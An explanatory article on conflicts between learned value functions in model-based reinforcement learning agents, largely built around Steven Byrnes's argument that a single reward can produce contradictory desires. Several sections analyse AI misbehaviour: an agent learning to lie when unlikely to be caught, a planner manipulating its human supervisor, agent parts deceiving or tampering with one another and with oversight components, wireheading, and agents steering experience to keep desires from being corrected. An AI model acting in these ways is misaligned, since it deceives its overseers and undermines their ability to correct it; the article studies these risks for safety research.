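# Internal conflicts between learned value functions in model-based reinforcement learning agents

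## World models, value functions and what counts as a conflict

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will lead to and uses those predictions to choose what to do. This requires estimating how good each predicted outcome is in the long run, and many designs contain several such estimates. An internal conflict exists when these estimates favour different actions for reasons that better data would not remove. Such conflicts matter to AI safety because they might lead an agent to do things its designers never intended, even if the reward was carefully written. Psychologists and economists study a similar problem in people who plan to work the next day but put it off again when the day comes.

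### The parts of a model-based agent

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state and takes an action. It then receives a reward and a new state, which depends only on the old state and the action. The reward function scores what happens to the agent during learning. Designers write it by hand or train it, for instance on human judgements. The world model is the agent's learned prediction of what its actions will lead to. The value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, an action or a plan. The policy, or actor, is a learned mapping from situations to actions. The planner uses the world model to compare possible courses of action before the agent takes one.

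*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a method as model-based if it uses a model, learned or given, and stores a learned value function or policy for the whole range of states. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, meets this definition even though its programmers gave it the rules. A program that learns a model but plans from scratch each time, without storing such a value function or policy, does not meet it.

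Reward arrives one step at a time, while the value function is the agent's fallible forecast of total future reward. The agent generally cannot evaluate the reward function in situations it only imagines, so it also learns a reward model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* why it is useful to have both a value function and a reward model. If the value drops suddenly halfway through an imagined sequence, the reward model helps to show whether the agent has just collected an expected reward or its value estimates are inconsistent.

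The quantity that the value function estimates is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Small differences in γ greatly change how much distant rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward 28 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value, while at γ = 0.997, the setting used for the agent Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), the same is true of a reward 1,000 steps away.

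The return also depends on what the agent does later, so a value is defined only for some assumed future behaviour. V(s) is the average return from state s if the agent follows a particular policy from there on.

Agents commonly learn V by temporal-difference learning. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent adjusts its old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

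The target, r + γV(s′), is one real reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Dreamer 4 uses a version that blends targets from several steps ahead.

### One decision, with numbers

Suppose a cleaning robot stands in a hallway and can turn into the kitchen or the study. Its discount factor γ is 0.9. For each room, the planner runs the world model two steps forward, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the critic to estimate the value of the state where the prediction stops.

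| Plan | Reward, step 1 | Reward, step 2 | Value of the state after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.85 |
| Study | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 5.52 |

The robot turns into the kitchen because of the critic's estimate. If it had used only the two predicted rewards, it would have chosen the study, 3.9 to 2.8.

Now suppose somebody has already swept the kitchen doorway, so the real reward for the first step is 0 instead of 1. The critic had valued the hallway at 6.85 and the kitchen at 6.5. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, which is 1 lower than the old hallway estimate. With α = 0.1, the critic lowers that estimate to 6.75.

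Designs differ in when they do this sort of calculation. *LaLa-World* (2026) distinguishes MuZero (DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model) and the TD-MPC family, which plan with predicted rewards and values, from the Dreamer family, which trains an actor and a critic on imagined sequences. A Dreamer agent's policy then acts without searching, so any competition between value estimates would have to affect the policy during training.

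In late 2026, agents with all these parts are still mostly research systems. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, from recorded play alone. TD-MPC2, a 2024 design for continuous control, remains a base for new work such as *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) builds a world model, a value function and a policy around a model of images and text. Robotics may come next. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* that Hafner and Yan have founded a company to build world models for humanoid robots. The label "world model" also covers systems that pursue no reward, such as the interactive simulator that Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) present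 in *Genie 4*. A language model trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, is essentially a policy over words. Some training methods add a critic, but in ordinary use no separate planner runs a world model and compares values before the model answers. Any planning the model does is learned and happens within a single network.

The line between model-based and model-free agents is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove that value-based agents without an explicit model come to encode an accurate one if they train on a rich enough set of reward functions. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports similar experimental evidence from a model-free agent in the survival game Crafter. Changing one item in the observed state while keeping everything else fixed shifted the agent's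 value estimate in ways that reflected the game's rules. Conflicts between values therefore need not be limited to agents with separately labelled components, but they are easier to study in those agents because, as Byrnes points out, one can at least locate the value function in the computer's memory.

### How one agent comes to hold several value estimates

The robot above had one critic. Designers have a number of reasons to build in more:

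- A separate value function for each goal. The reward in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated test, is a sum of parts for landing, crashing, fuel use, staying upright and so on. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train one value estimate for each part, so that engineers can see which of them drives a decision.
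- A separate value function for each time horizon, with a low γ in one and a high γ in another.
- A separate value function for each subtask. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the "demons" of an earlier architecture, Horde, each of which estimates values for its own policy and its own substitute reward.
- One value function for reward and another for safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists models that predict collisions and broken constraints alongside models that predict reward, and a second critic can add up those costs over time.
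- Several estimates of a single goal. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, trains two critics on the same reward and takes the lower figure, because a policy that maximises one critic's output tends to exploit its overestimates.

### Disagreement, conflict and trade-off

Two critics trained on the same reward, for the same policy and with the same γ, can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. This is an estimate disagreement, and enough experience should shrink it. In a conflict of objectives, the two value functions would still recommend different actions if both were accurate. For example, if the robot has one value function for clean floors and another for a full battery, no amount of data will make them rank the rooms the same way.

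Whether an agent with different goals is divided depends on how it combines the values it assigns to them. If it chooses by one fixed weighting of the goals, it is making a trade-off, and no goal works against another's influence.

Let the reward be a weighted sum of parts, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for any one policy and any one discount factor

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a)

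where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. MacGlashan and colleagues prove this for any number of parts. A planner that maximises the right-hand side is therefore maximising a single value function that somebody has written out in two pieces.

Suppose the robot gives cleaning a weight of 0.7 and battery a weight of 0.3. Going to the kitchen is worth 6 for cleaning and 1 for battery, so its weighted value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5. Going to the study is worth 3 and 5, for a weighted value of 3.6. The robot goes to the kitchen, and its battery runs lower than it might have, but the weighted sum already accounts for that. With an accurate model, the robot would gain nothing by first switching off its battery goal, unless the act of switching itself earned reward. The planner would score that plan with the same weights as every other plan, and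 anything the robot could do after the switch it could also do with the goal intact.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) presents a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that gives conditions under which the weights on an agent's goals must be fixed. Suppose the ranking of uncertain prospects under each goal, and the agent's overall ranking, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever they rank equally under every goal. Then the overall value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state and under every policy.

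A goal's weight is a poor guide to how much it matters in a given decision. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a reward component's influence, meaning how much the chosen action would change if that component were removed from the sum. A component can contribute a large value but have almost no influence because the agent will receive that value whatever it does. A component can also have little influence because a stronger one outweighs it, which is an ordinary trade-off.

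Their experiments also show conflicts between gradients, which are distinct from conflicts between objectives. When one network learns many value estimates at once, the updates that improve one estimate can worsen another. In a simulated walking task called Ant, rare episodes that ended early produced large value errors and severe gradient conflicts, and the agent with a split value function did worse than the undivided one. A training method that reconciles the updates fixed this problem. With that method, the split agent slightly outperformed the undivided one across all eight test tasks. This is consistent with the algebra, since splitting the value function does not give the agent new objectives.

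### When a trade-off becomes a conflict

The equation for Q holds if the weights stay fixed, all the parts share one discount factor, and all refer to the same future behaviour. If any of these conditions fails, the agent can later act differently from how it planned.

If the robot's weights swap at night to 0.3 for cleaning and 0.7 for battery, the kitchen is then worth 2.5 and the study 4.4. A plan that the daytime weights favour will fail after dark, so a daytime planner that could foresee the swap would have a reason to prevent it. Animals seem to reweight goals constantly. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a plan that leads to a lot of food becomes more desirable when the animal is hungry and less desirable when it is full. Reweighting alone is not a conflict, because a single value function can learn that eating is good when hungry and bad when full, and the agent can use it to plan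 ahead for both conditions. A conflict arises when the agent uses its current weights to evaluate a future in which it will act on different ones.

Unequal discount factors have the same effect even if the weights stay fixed. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses at each step between play, which gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted values gives 1.00 for playing for ever, 3.00 for working for ever, and 3.20 for playing once and then working for ever. So the agent plays today and plans to work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever, the worst of the three. This happens because play has the larger immediate reward (0.5 against 0.3), but work has the larger discounted reward one step ahead (0.27 against 0.25). Pitis proves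 that goals with different discount factors cannot in general be merged into one consistent objective whose reward depends only on the present state and action. They can be merged if the reward may also depend on the past, for instance on how often the agent has already played, but this requires one extra parameter for each goal.

Value functions can also rest on different assumptions about later behaviour. In a method called Q-decomposition, each goal has its own learner, and an arbiter adds up their values and picks the action with the highest total. Turning several recommendations into one action is called arbitration. If each learner uses ordinary Q-learning, its target is r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′), which assumes that the next action will be the best one for its own goal. Suppose one action in the next state is worth 10 to the first goal and nothing to the second, and the other action is worth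 the reverse. Each learner values that state at 10, and the arbiter adds these to 20, though no action delivers more than 10 in total. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the established name for this mistake, the illusion of control. It can produce an attractor, a state in which the agent stays for ever because each value function is computed as if its own goal will determine later actions. Training every learner on the actions that the arbiter selects corrects the mistake. All the values then refer to one policy, the equation for Q holds again, and only a trade-off between the goals remains.

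The most worrying change is one that lets one value function alter another's influence. This ability is harmless while the weights are fixed and shared, because the robot had nothing to gain by switching off its battery goal. If the weights shift or the value functions discount the future at different rates, the agent may have a reason to use it. The daytime robot might lock the study door before evening. This is precommitment, an action taken now to remove or penalise an option the agent expects to want later, and it requires a world model good enough to predict the agent's own future choices. A more capable agent might also steer its own experience so that the rival value function learns different values. If Byrnes is right that a single reward function can leave an agent with contradictory desires, all of this could happen without a designer installing rival goals on purpose.

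## Byrnes's argument that one reward function produces contradictory desires

Steven Byrnes made this claim in March 2021 in *My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021). The essay describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn and plan across most of the tasks people can do, might come to pursue goals that nobody chose for it. Byrnes argues from a guess about how researchers will build AGI, takes most of his examples from human psychology, and reports no experiments. He announced the essay in *A case for AGI safety research far in advance* (Byrnes, 2021), where he describes it as old and new AI safety ideas recast for one particular design, including the old idea that agents tend to modify themselves to become more coherent.

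### The agent Byrnes has in mind

The agent learns its world model, value function and planner, while programmers write its reward function. Byrnes expects this design partly because it extends existing programs such as MuZero. He also thinks the human brain works roughly this way, so either neuroscientists or computer scientists could arrive at the design. The learned parts start out random and acquire common sense over one very long run. He expects researchers to focus mostly on those parts and keep the reward function simple, such as one that gives points for correct answers to mathematics problems.

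Byrnes assumes that the agent keeps learning after its release. If it picks up the idea of differentiating both sides of an equation during a conversation, it must store that idea in its world model to use it again. To learn when the idea helps, it must also assign the idea a value and update it with experience. Breaking a problem into parts requires the same ability. If the agent wants to invent a better microscope and notices that a smaller laser would make this possible, the value function must mark "inventing a smaller laser" as valuable too.

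He also assumes that the value function scores the concepts in the world model. A person can like football only because she has a concept of it, and she cannot want or plan to hear a pattern of sounds she has never come across, even though it might be rewarding. The reward function reads whatever its programmers connected to it, such as a button or a camera feed that passes through a trained classifier, so it can score things for which the agent has no concept yet. The agent can also like or dislike ideas that the reward function cannot score, such as the universe being infinite or surgery to alter its own reward function. Since the planner follows the value function, the agent can form goals around ideas that the reward function never directly corrects.

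### How one reward becomes several desires

Byrnes likes the idea of eating candy because it tastes good, and he also likes the idea of not eating candy because that is healthy. Both desires belong to one value function, trained by one reward function. In his account, the brain's reward function includes a detector for tasty food, a detector for pain and probably hundreds of other signals. Sweet tastes raise the value of "eating candy", while other experiences, perhaps a toothache or a doctor's praise, raise the value of "staying healthy". The learning algorithm adjusts a concept's value when that concept seems to explain a reward, and no step in the process checks that the resulting desires are consistent for every plan.

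Byrnes expects reward functions in general to work like this. A designer might write one to balance several motivations and get an agent that pursues only one of them, because that motivation cut off the others' influence while they were weak. He doubts that anyone could predict which motivation would win.

Byrnes argues that a reward function expressing a single consistent goal can still produce conflicting desires. A goal that is consistent to the designer may not match any one concept in the agent's world model, in which case learning spreads the value over several concepts that each capture part of the goal. Suppose a programmer wants the agent's only goal to be doing what she wants, and what she wants most is to stop climate change. The agent may also come to value stopping climate change as an end in itself. If she later asks it to drop the climate project, its desire to do what she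 wants will conflict with its desire to stop climate change.

This could happen easily if, as Byrnes believes, the brain's value function has no built-in distinction between ends and means. In the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, he gives the example of putting on his shoes to buy candy. At first he does it because he pictures himself eating the candy ten minutes later. After many trips, putting on the shoes has gained a value of its own, and he no longer needs to picture the candy. Temporal-difference learning is meant to produce this effect by passing value back from each state to the one before. But a stored value can outlast the reason for it, at least until the agent acts on it and gets less reward than expected.

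### Ambiguous rewards and misplaced credit

Byrnes lists ambiguity in the rewards as a separate problem, but it also helps explain how contradictory desires arise. Any finite history of rewards fits many value functions that disagree about new situations. One of his examples is a penalty for lying, which could equally be a penalty for getting caught lying.

Suppose the agent's overseers catch every lie during training and give the agent a reward of −1 for each one. "Lying" and "getting caught" then always occur together, so the learning algorithm can divide the penalty between them in any proportion. After training, the agent has a chance to tell a lie that would gain it something worth 0.5, with a 10% chance of getting caught. Honesty is worth 0.

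| Penalty on "lying" | Penalty on "getting caught" | Forecast for a lie in training | Value of the new lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

All three agents predict the training rewards perfectly, so training no longer changes them. The first two refuse to tell the new lie and the third tells it. The agent in the middle row has two desires that came from the same penalty, one to avoid lying and one to avoid getting caught. In training, each lowered the value of a lie by 0.5. The desire to avoid lying still lowers the value of the new lie by 0.5, but the desire to avoid getting caught lowers it by only 0.05. If less than about 0.44 of the penalty were assigned to "lying", this agent would lie too.

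The order in which the agent learns concepts can affect how the penalty is divided among them. If the agent has the concept "getting caught" when training begins and forms the concept "lying" only later, "getting caught" may already account for the whole penalty. The prediction error is then zero, so "lying" gains no value.

Further experience would not necessarily help. The overseers can only penalise lies that they detect, so the reward function actually penalises getting caught. An agent that sometimes lies successfully will learn this, and its value function will become more accurate but move further from what the designers wanted. An agent that never risks a lie, like the one in the middle row, never gets this experience and keeps both desires.

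Credit assignment is the step in which the learning algorithm attributes a surprising reward to a cause and changes that cause's value. As an example of a failure, Byrnes describes how the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had fallen in love, when she was coming down with flu. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, revised 2026), part of his series on AGI that works like the brain, adds the case of a man whom Tessa punches in the stomach. If he mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, he will be nervous around Jessa from then on. Pleasant meetings with Jessa would correct the mistake, but his nervousness gives him a reason to avoid them.

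Credit assignment can also go wrong because the world model lacks the right concept. Early in training it has no concepts, and even later it may have none that corresponds closely to what the reward function measures. In the same chapter, Byrnes argues that the value function is least reliable on new ideas, because it can only score them by their resemblance to old ones. This is a serious weakness in an agent whose usefulness depends on having new ideas.

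### Songbirds and the case for separate rewards

Three months after the threat model, Byrnes argued in *Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) that a single reward signal is sometimes the wrong tool. The title responds to *Reward Is Enough*, where David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind argue that maximising reward is enough to produce abilities such as perception and language. Byrnes says he is not sure how far he disagrees with them, because the paper does not clearly separate learning within one lifetime from evolution.

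Byrnes's main example is a young bird learning to sing. A fixed mechanism in its brain judges how good the song sounds. For the bird to improve its song, the reward should be higher when the song sounds better. But the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. For that decision, practising should be more rewarding when the song sounds worse.

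Rewarding the rate of improvement fails too, because a bird that improves slowly would find practice dull even though it ought to keep going. Rewarding the bird for wanting to sing well would require the bird to have that complicated thought and its genes to identify it. Byrnes proposes sending different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes receives more reward for better singing, and the part that decides whether to practise receives more reward for practising when the singing is bad. Citing Fee and Goldberg (2011), he says the same solution evolved.

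One reader replied that a single reward for good singing could be enough if the bird explored and noticed that it was getting better. Some arithmetic supports this for a far-sighted bird. Suppose foraging is worth 3 a day forever, while singing is worth nothing for 30 days of practice and 10 a day after that. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, foraging is worth 30 in total and singing about 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, foraging is worth 300 and singing about 740. A bird with the higher discount factor needs no special reward for practising, provided it can predict its own improvement. The separate signals look like a shortcut for an animal that cannot plan that far ahead. The reader later withdrew most of his comment because he had assumed a perfect reward signal, and Byrnes's argument was about imperfect ones.

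Experiments on birds support part of this account. *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Chen and Goldberg, 2020) compares a bird that unexpectedly hits the right note to a thirsty monkey that unexpectedly receives juice. In both animals, neurons that release dopamine become active, and in the bird this reinforces the successful variation. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes how researchers put young male zebra finches in separate soundproof rooms and let them practise whenever they liked, so the motivation had to come from the birds themselves. Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* covers a study in which dopamine rose when a bird sang well for its age and fell when it sang badly. Dopamine also stayed above its normal level whenever the bird was singing, however good the song was.

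The last result suggests that birds get some reward simply for practising, as Byrnes's account requires. It does not show that practice becomes more rewarding when the song is worse, because a constant bonus for singing would explain the result equally well.

One of the bird's two signals affects which notes it sings and the other affects how it spends its time, so their objectives do not conflict. They would conflict if the part that schedules practice could also influence the notes. Under Byrnes's rule, that part earns more reward for practising when the song is bad, so it would have a reason to keep the song bad. A finch presumably cannot plan this, but a capable artificial planner might.

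Byrnes argues that some parts of an agent should not learn from reward at all. He imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain changes after every bad experience to make that experience less likely. On a camping trip, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is sensible. He is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to recognise a spider. To avoid this kind of wishful thinking, perception has to learn from whether its predictions come true.

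### Rewarding plans and words separately

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to an AGI trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network searches for designs and another chooses what to tell its human supervisor. If both learn from one reward and the agent ends up caring too much about solar panels, it may manipulate the supervisor into helping the project. Byrnes suggests giving the part that chooses words its own reward for clear and honest communication, with no credit for progress on the panel. He says he has no specific plan for doing this, but he would be surprised if the safest possible design used the same reward for both jobs.

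This would deliberately create an agent whose parts have different aims. Byrnes thinks such an agent can be stable, and gives the example of an agent made up of himself and the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero does not share his goals, such as world peace, but he has no wish to change it because it only plays chess. If it were an arbitrarily powerful planner, he would want it to share his goals. He accepts that the parts of a more capable agent might start to deceive or hack into one another.

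Byrnes thinks the danger is greatest in the middle of training. Early on, the planner is too incompetent to undermine the other parts. Later, if all goes well, it will be corrigible, meaning that it accepts human correction, and it will approve of how its designers built it. In the period between, which Byrnes calls the Fraught Valley, the planner is clever enough to interfere but does not yet have the right motivation. He proposes to shorten this period by making the other parts harder to tamper with and by installing good motivations earlier, perhaps by teaching the agent about itself late in training. When a reader said that information should not flow back from an oversight system into the agent, Byrnes agreed that strong barriers between the planner and the part that chooses words would probably be better.

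### A planner with aims of its own

A reader of Byrnes's later work raised the worry to him that the planner might also have aims that differ from the value function's. The planner has to come up with clever ideas, so it may be the most capable part of the agent, while the value function is fairly simple. If the planner learned to pursue its own goal, it could propose plans that served that goal and that the value function wrongly scored highly. The agent would then misbehave even if the reward function was right and the value function normally predicted it well. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on a broader version of this problem, uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that searches for ways to achieve its own goal.

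Byrnes considers this unlikely in the design he has in mind. Programmers who deliberately build a world model will have it search through plausible models of the world, which is a very inefficient way to find a complete planning agent. They will also have already written the planning and learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes focuses on what he regards as the ordinary danger, in which every part works as intended and the agent carries out a catastrophic plan.

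The reader then suggested a route that needs no hidden agent. A person who asks herself what her goals are and checks whether a plan would achieve them often ends up with a better plan, so her value function may learn to trust such reasoning. Her stated beliefs about her goals would then largely determine her choices, and in unfamiliar situations they could lead her to act in ways that her value function alone would not have. For example, saving 1,000 lives does not feel 1,000 times better than saving one, but a person who calculates may act as if it does.

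Byrnes replied that the world model predicts whether a plan will work and the value function evaluates whether its result is desirable. Somebody could declare that her goal is to increase the share of shirts with an odd number of buttons, but the idea would not motivate her, because it isn't connected to any reward she has experienced. The value function also keeps learning, and it lowers its prediction when a reward it predicted does not come. The reader accepted that this ruled out one of his examples, in which a person keeps enjoying productive thinking whatever goal it serves. He still thought that explicit calculation, more than the value function, would drive a very capable agent's long-term plans.

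A planner can exploit the value function's mistakes without having any aims. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans that are all worth nothing, and the value function's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring plan will, on average, seem to be worth about 3.2. The more plans the planner considers, the more it favours those that the value function overrates. An observer who saw only the chosen plans might find it difficult to tell whether the planner had aims of its own.

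### Objections from readers

A commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* objected to Byrnes's claim that the value function must be misaligned with the reward function because the two take different inputs. The commenter pointed out that the two aren't meant to be equal. If an agent earns reward for being high up and is about to go down a slide, its reward is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom. The relevant test is whether the value function solves the Bellman equation, which requires the value of each state to equal the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Byrnes agreed that he had been careless, and the essay now compares the value function with the sum of the rewards.

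The Bellman equation gives "misaligned" a precise meaning, but it does not define what designers should aim for. A perfectly accurate value function would give a very high score to wireheading, a plan to seize control of the reward signal and set it as high as possible. Byrnes concludes in *The technical alignment problem* that he would rather have a value function that got this prediction wrong. He proposes judging each change in the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what its designers intended.

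The same commenter doubted that the value function would score each concept separately, because a neural network is more likely to produce one value from its whole internal state. Byrnes conceded the point and said he had been thinking of networks that, like the brain, break a scene into parts. This matters for his argument because an agent with a single overall score doesn't store its desires separately. It can still value the same plan differently depending on context, but researchers would have to infer its desires from its choices or from the inside of the network.

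The commenter also thought Byrnes was wrong to call learning after deployment unavoidable, arguing that reinforcement learning was moving towards training on recorded data and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, suggested a system with enough varied training could pick up new ideas within a conversation without changing its network. Dreamer 4 is a later example of training on recorded data. Byrnes replied that many reasonable people held this view and that it was hard to know. Another reader observed that the argument might not need continuous learning, because repeatedly updating and re-releasing a system would have much the same effect. That seems right for desires that form slowly. It applies less to an agent that changes its own values within a single task, which would need either continuous learning or some form of memory that does the same job.

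A different objection to the songbird argument was that a trick that works for evolution may fail for human designers. Evolution can try out millions of birds in a stable environment and adjust the strength of each drive until the combination works, but the balance can fail when the environment changes. The reader gave the example of people who freeze their credit cards in ice to stop themselves from spending. An AGI would change its surroundings, its abilities and perhaps its own code much faster than any animal. Byrnes accepted that this might be true but saw no way to avoid agents with competing parts. If the agent is defined broadly enough to include the training process and the people who give feedback, every learning agent already contains something that is trying to change its goals. He also expects an agent in a complicated world to have many partial desires, just as it has many partial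 beliefs, and some of those desires will clash.

### Are summed desires only a trade-off?

Byrnes describes the value function as something like a large table that gives each concept in a thought a positive or negative score and adds the scores up. If the scores never change, the agent trades off its desire for candy against its desire for health. For example, if eating candy scores +6 and harming its health scores −4, the total is +2, so the agent eats the candy. Like the robot with its fixed weights, it has no reason to act against either desire.

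The candy example therefore depends on hunger. If the score for eating candy falls to +2 after lunch, the total becomes −2. An agent that applies the after-lunch score to the coming evening has a reason to get rid of the candy, although it will want the candy again by evening.

But this agent's forecast is mistaken, because it will be hungry in the evening and an accurate forecast of its reward would use the evening's appetite. With one reward function and one discount factor, throwing the candy away has only one correct value, which does not depend on how hungry the agent is when it considers this. By the strict definition, then, contradictory desires that come from a single reward are estimate disagreements, not a conflict of objectives.

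These errors could still be as harmful as a real conflict, because they may never get corrected. The agent that throws away its candy does not find out how much it would have enjoyed it, and the man who avoids Jessa does not learn that she is harmless. An agent that understood how it learned could also deliberately avoid any experience that would change a desire it wanted to keep. Byrnes compares this to people who leave their phones across the room so they are less tempted to check Facebook. He does not expect the value function to reliably become accurate, and he suspects that it may not become accurate at all with the methods available when people build AGI.

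### Which premises are empirical

A limited set of rewards is logically consistent with many value functions, as the example of the lie shows. The rest of the argument depends on facts about agents that mostly do not exist yet.

We can only predict whether anyone will build AGI from a world model, a planner and a value function. Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that the good behaviour of language models is weak evidence about agents of this kind, because language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. If he is right, evidence about these agents has to come from reinforcement learning or from animals. If future systems are mainly language models with some reinforcement learning added, his argument applies to them less directly.

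Researchers also need empirical evidence to tell how often training divides value between several concepts, because the algebra permits any division, including one in which a single concept gets all the value. They can look for divided goals by training an agent on one reward and then separating things that used to occur together, as experiments with games and mazes have done. To learn how long the division lasts, they need to watch agents that continue to learn after their situation has changed.

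The last step in Byrnes's argument, from having contradictory desires to acting against some of them, has the least evidence. It requires an agent whose scores vary over time and whose world model includes its own future choices. People meet both conditions, and they do throw away candy to keep themselves from eating it later. Byrnes doubts that a safe test could show in advance whether an artificial agent would act against its desires, because the agent will keep having new ideas after the test, and its values may change with them.

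## Agents with one value function for each goal

Byrnes's agent acquires several desires from a single reward. Designers can also deliberately give an agent separate goals, each with its own reward function and learner. An arbitration rule then combines the learners' value estimates to choose one action. Researchers call this modular reinforcement learning and use it mainly because several small problems are easier to learn than one large one.

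Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, use a game in which a rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid looks for food and avoids a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, so the game has 25³ = 15,625 states. A learner for food needs to track only the rabbit and the food, so it has 25² = 625 states, and a learner for the wolf has another 625.

The simplest arbitration rule is Q-decomposition, which adds up the learners' values. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that this has advantages over letting each learner recommend its highest-valued action. Suppose turning left is worth 10 to the first learner and 0 to the second, turning right is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and going straight is worth 8 to both. Neither learner would recommend going straight, but its total value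 is 16, compared with 10 for either turn.

### An agent that never moves

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how adding the values can go badly wrong. Their example has one state and three actions. The agent can stay where it is and receive nothing, take a reward r₁ that counts only for the first goal, or take a reward r₂ that counts only for the second. Taking either reward ends the task. Each learner uses ordinary Q-learning, so it values staying at γ times the best next action for its own goal. With r₁ = r₂ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

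| Action | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Take r₁ | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Take r₂ | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The agent stays. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the totals are the same and it stays again. It never receives any reward, although it could have received 1 at any time.

For any two positive rewards, staying wins if

γ(r₁ + r₂) > max(r₁, r₂)

With two equal rewards, the agent stays in place whenever γ is above 0.5. If one reward is 3 and the other is 1, γ must be above 0.75. If they are 10 and 1, it must be above about 0.91, so an agent with γ = 0.9 would take the larger reward. More goals make the problem worse. With ten equal rewards, of which the agent can take only one, it stays in place for any γ above 0.1.

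The cause is the illusion of control: learner 1 assumes that the agent will take r₁ next, and learner 2 assumes that it will take r₂. In symbols, the arbitrator computes

γ[max Q₁(s′, a′) + max Q₂(s′, a′)]

when it should compute

γ max[Q₁(s′, a′) + Q₂(s′, a′)]

The two are equal if one next action is best for both goals. Otherwise the first is larger, so the agent overestimates states in which its learners disagree. Laroche and colleagues define an attractor, for any number of learners with weights wⱼ, as a state x where

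max Σ wⱼQⱼ(x, a) < γ Σ wⱼ max Qⱼ(x, a)

Each maximum is over the actions a. The left side is the total for the best available action, and the right side is the apparent value of waiting one step. The paper proves that this inequality holds exactly when the agent would choose to stay if it could. If no action keeps the agent still, it may instead wander forever through a group of such states without reaching any goal.

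This resembles the problem of Buridan's ass, which is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose between food and water. A coin toss would save the ass because its options are equally good, but a random tie-break would not help the agent in the example, which strictly prefers staying. It would stay even if one reward were 1.2 and the other 1, since 0.9 × 2.2 is 1.98, which is more than 1.2.

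More experience would not help either. Q-learning's update does not depend on what the agent does next, so learner 1 can still value staying at 0.9 after the agent has stayed a million times. That value would be correct if the agent were going to pursue only the first goal, but it is wrong for the actual agent, and the update does not account for the difference. The goals do compete for the agent's one action, but the competition alone would not stop the agent from moving, because an accurate total would only make it indifferent between the two rewards.

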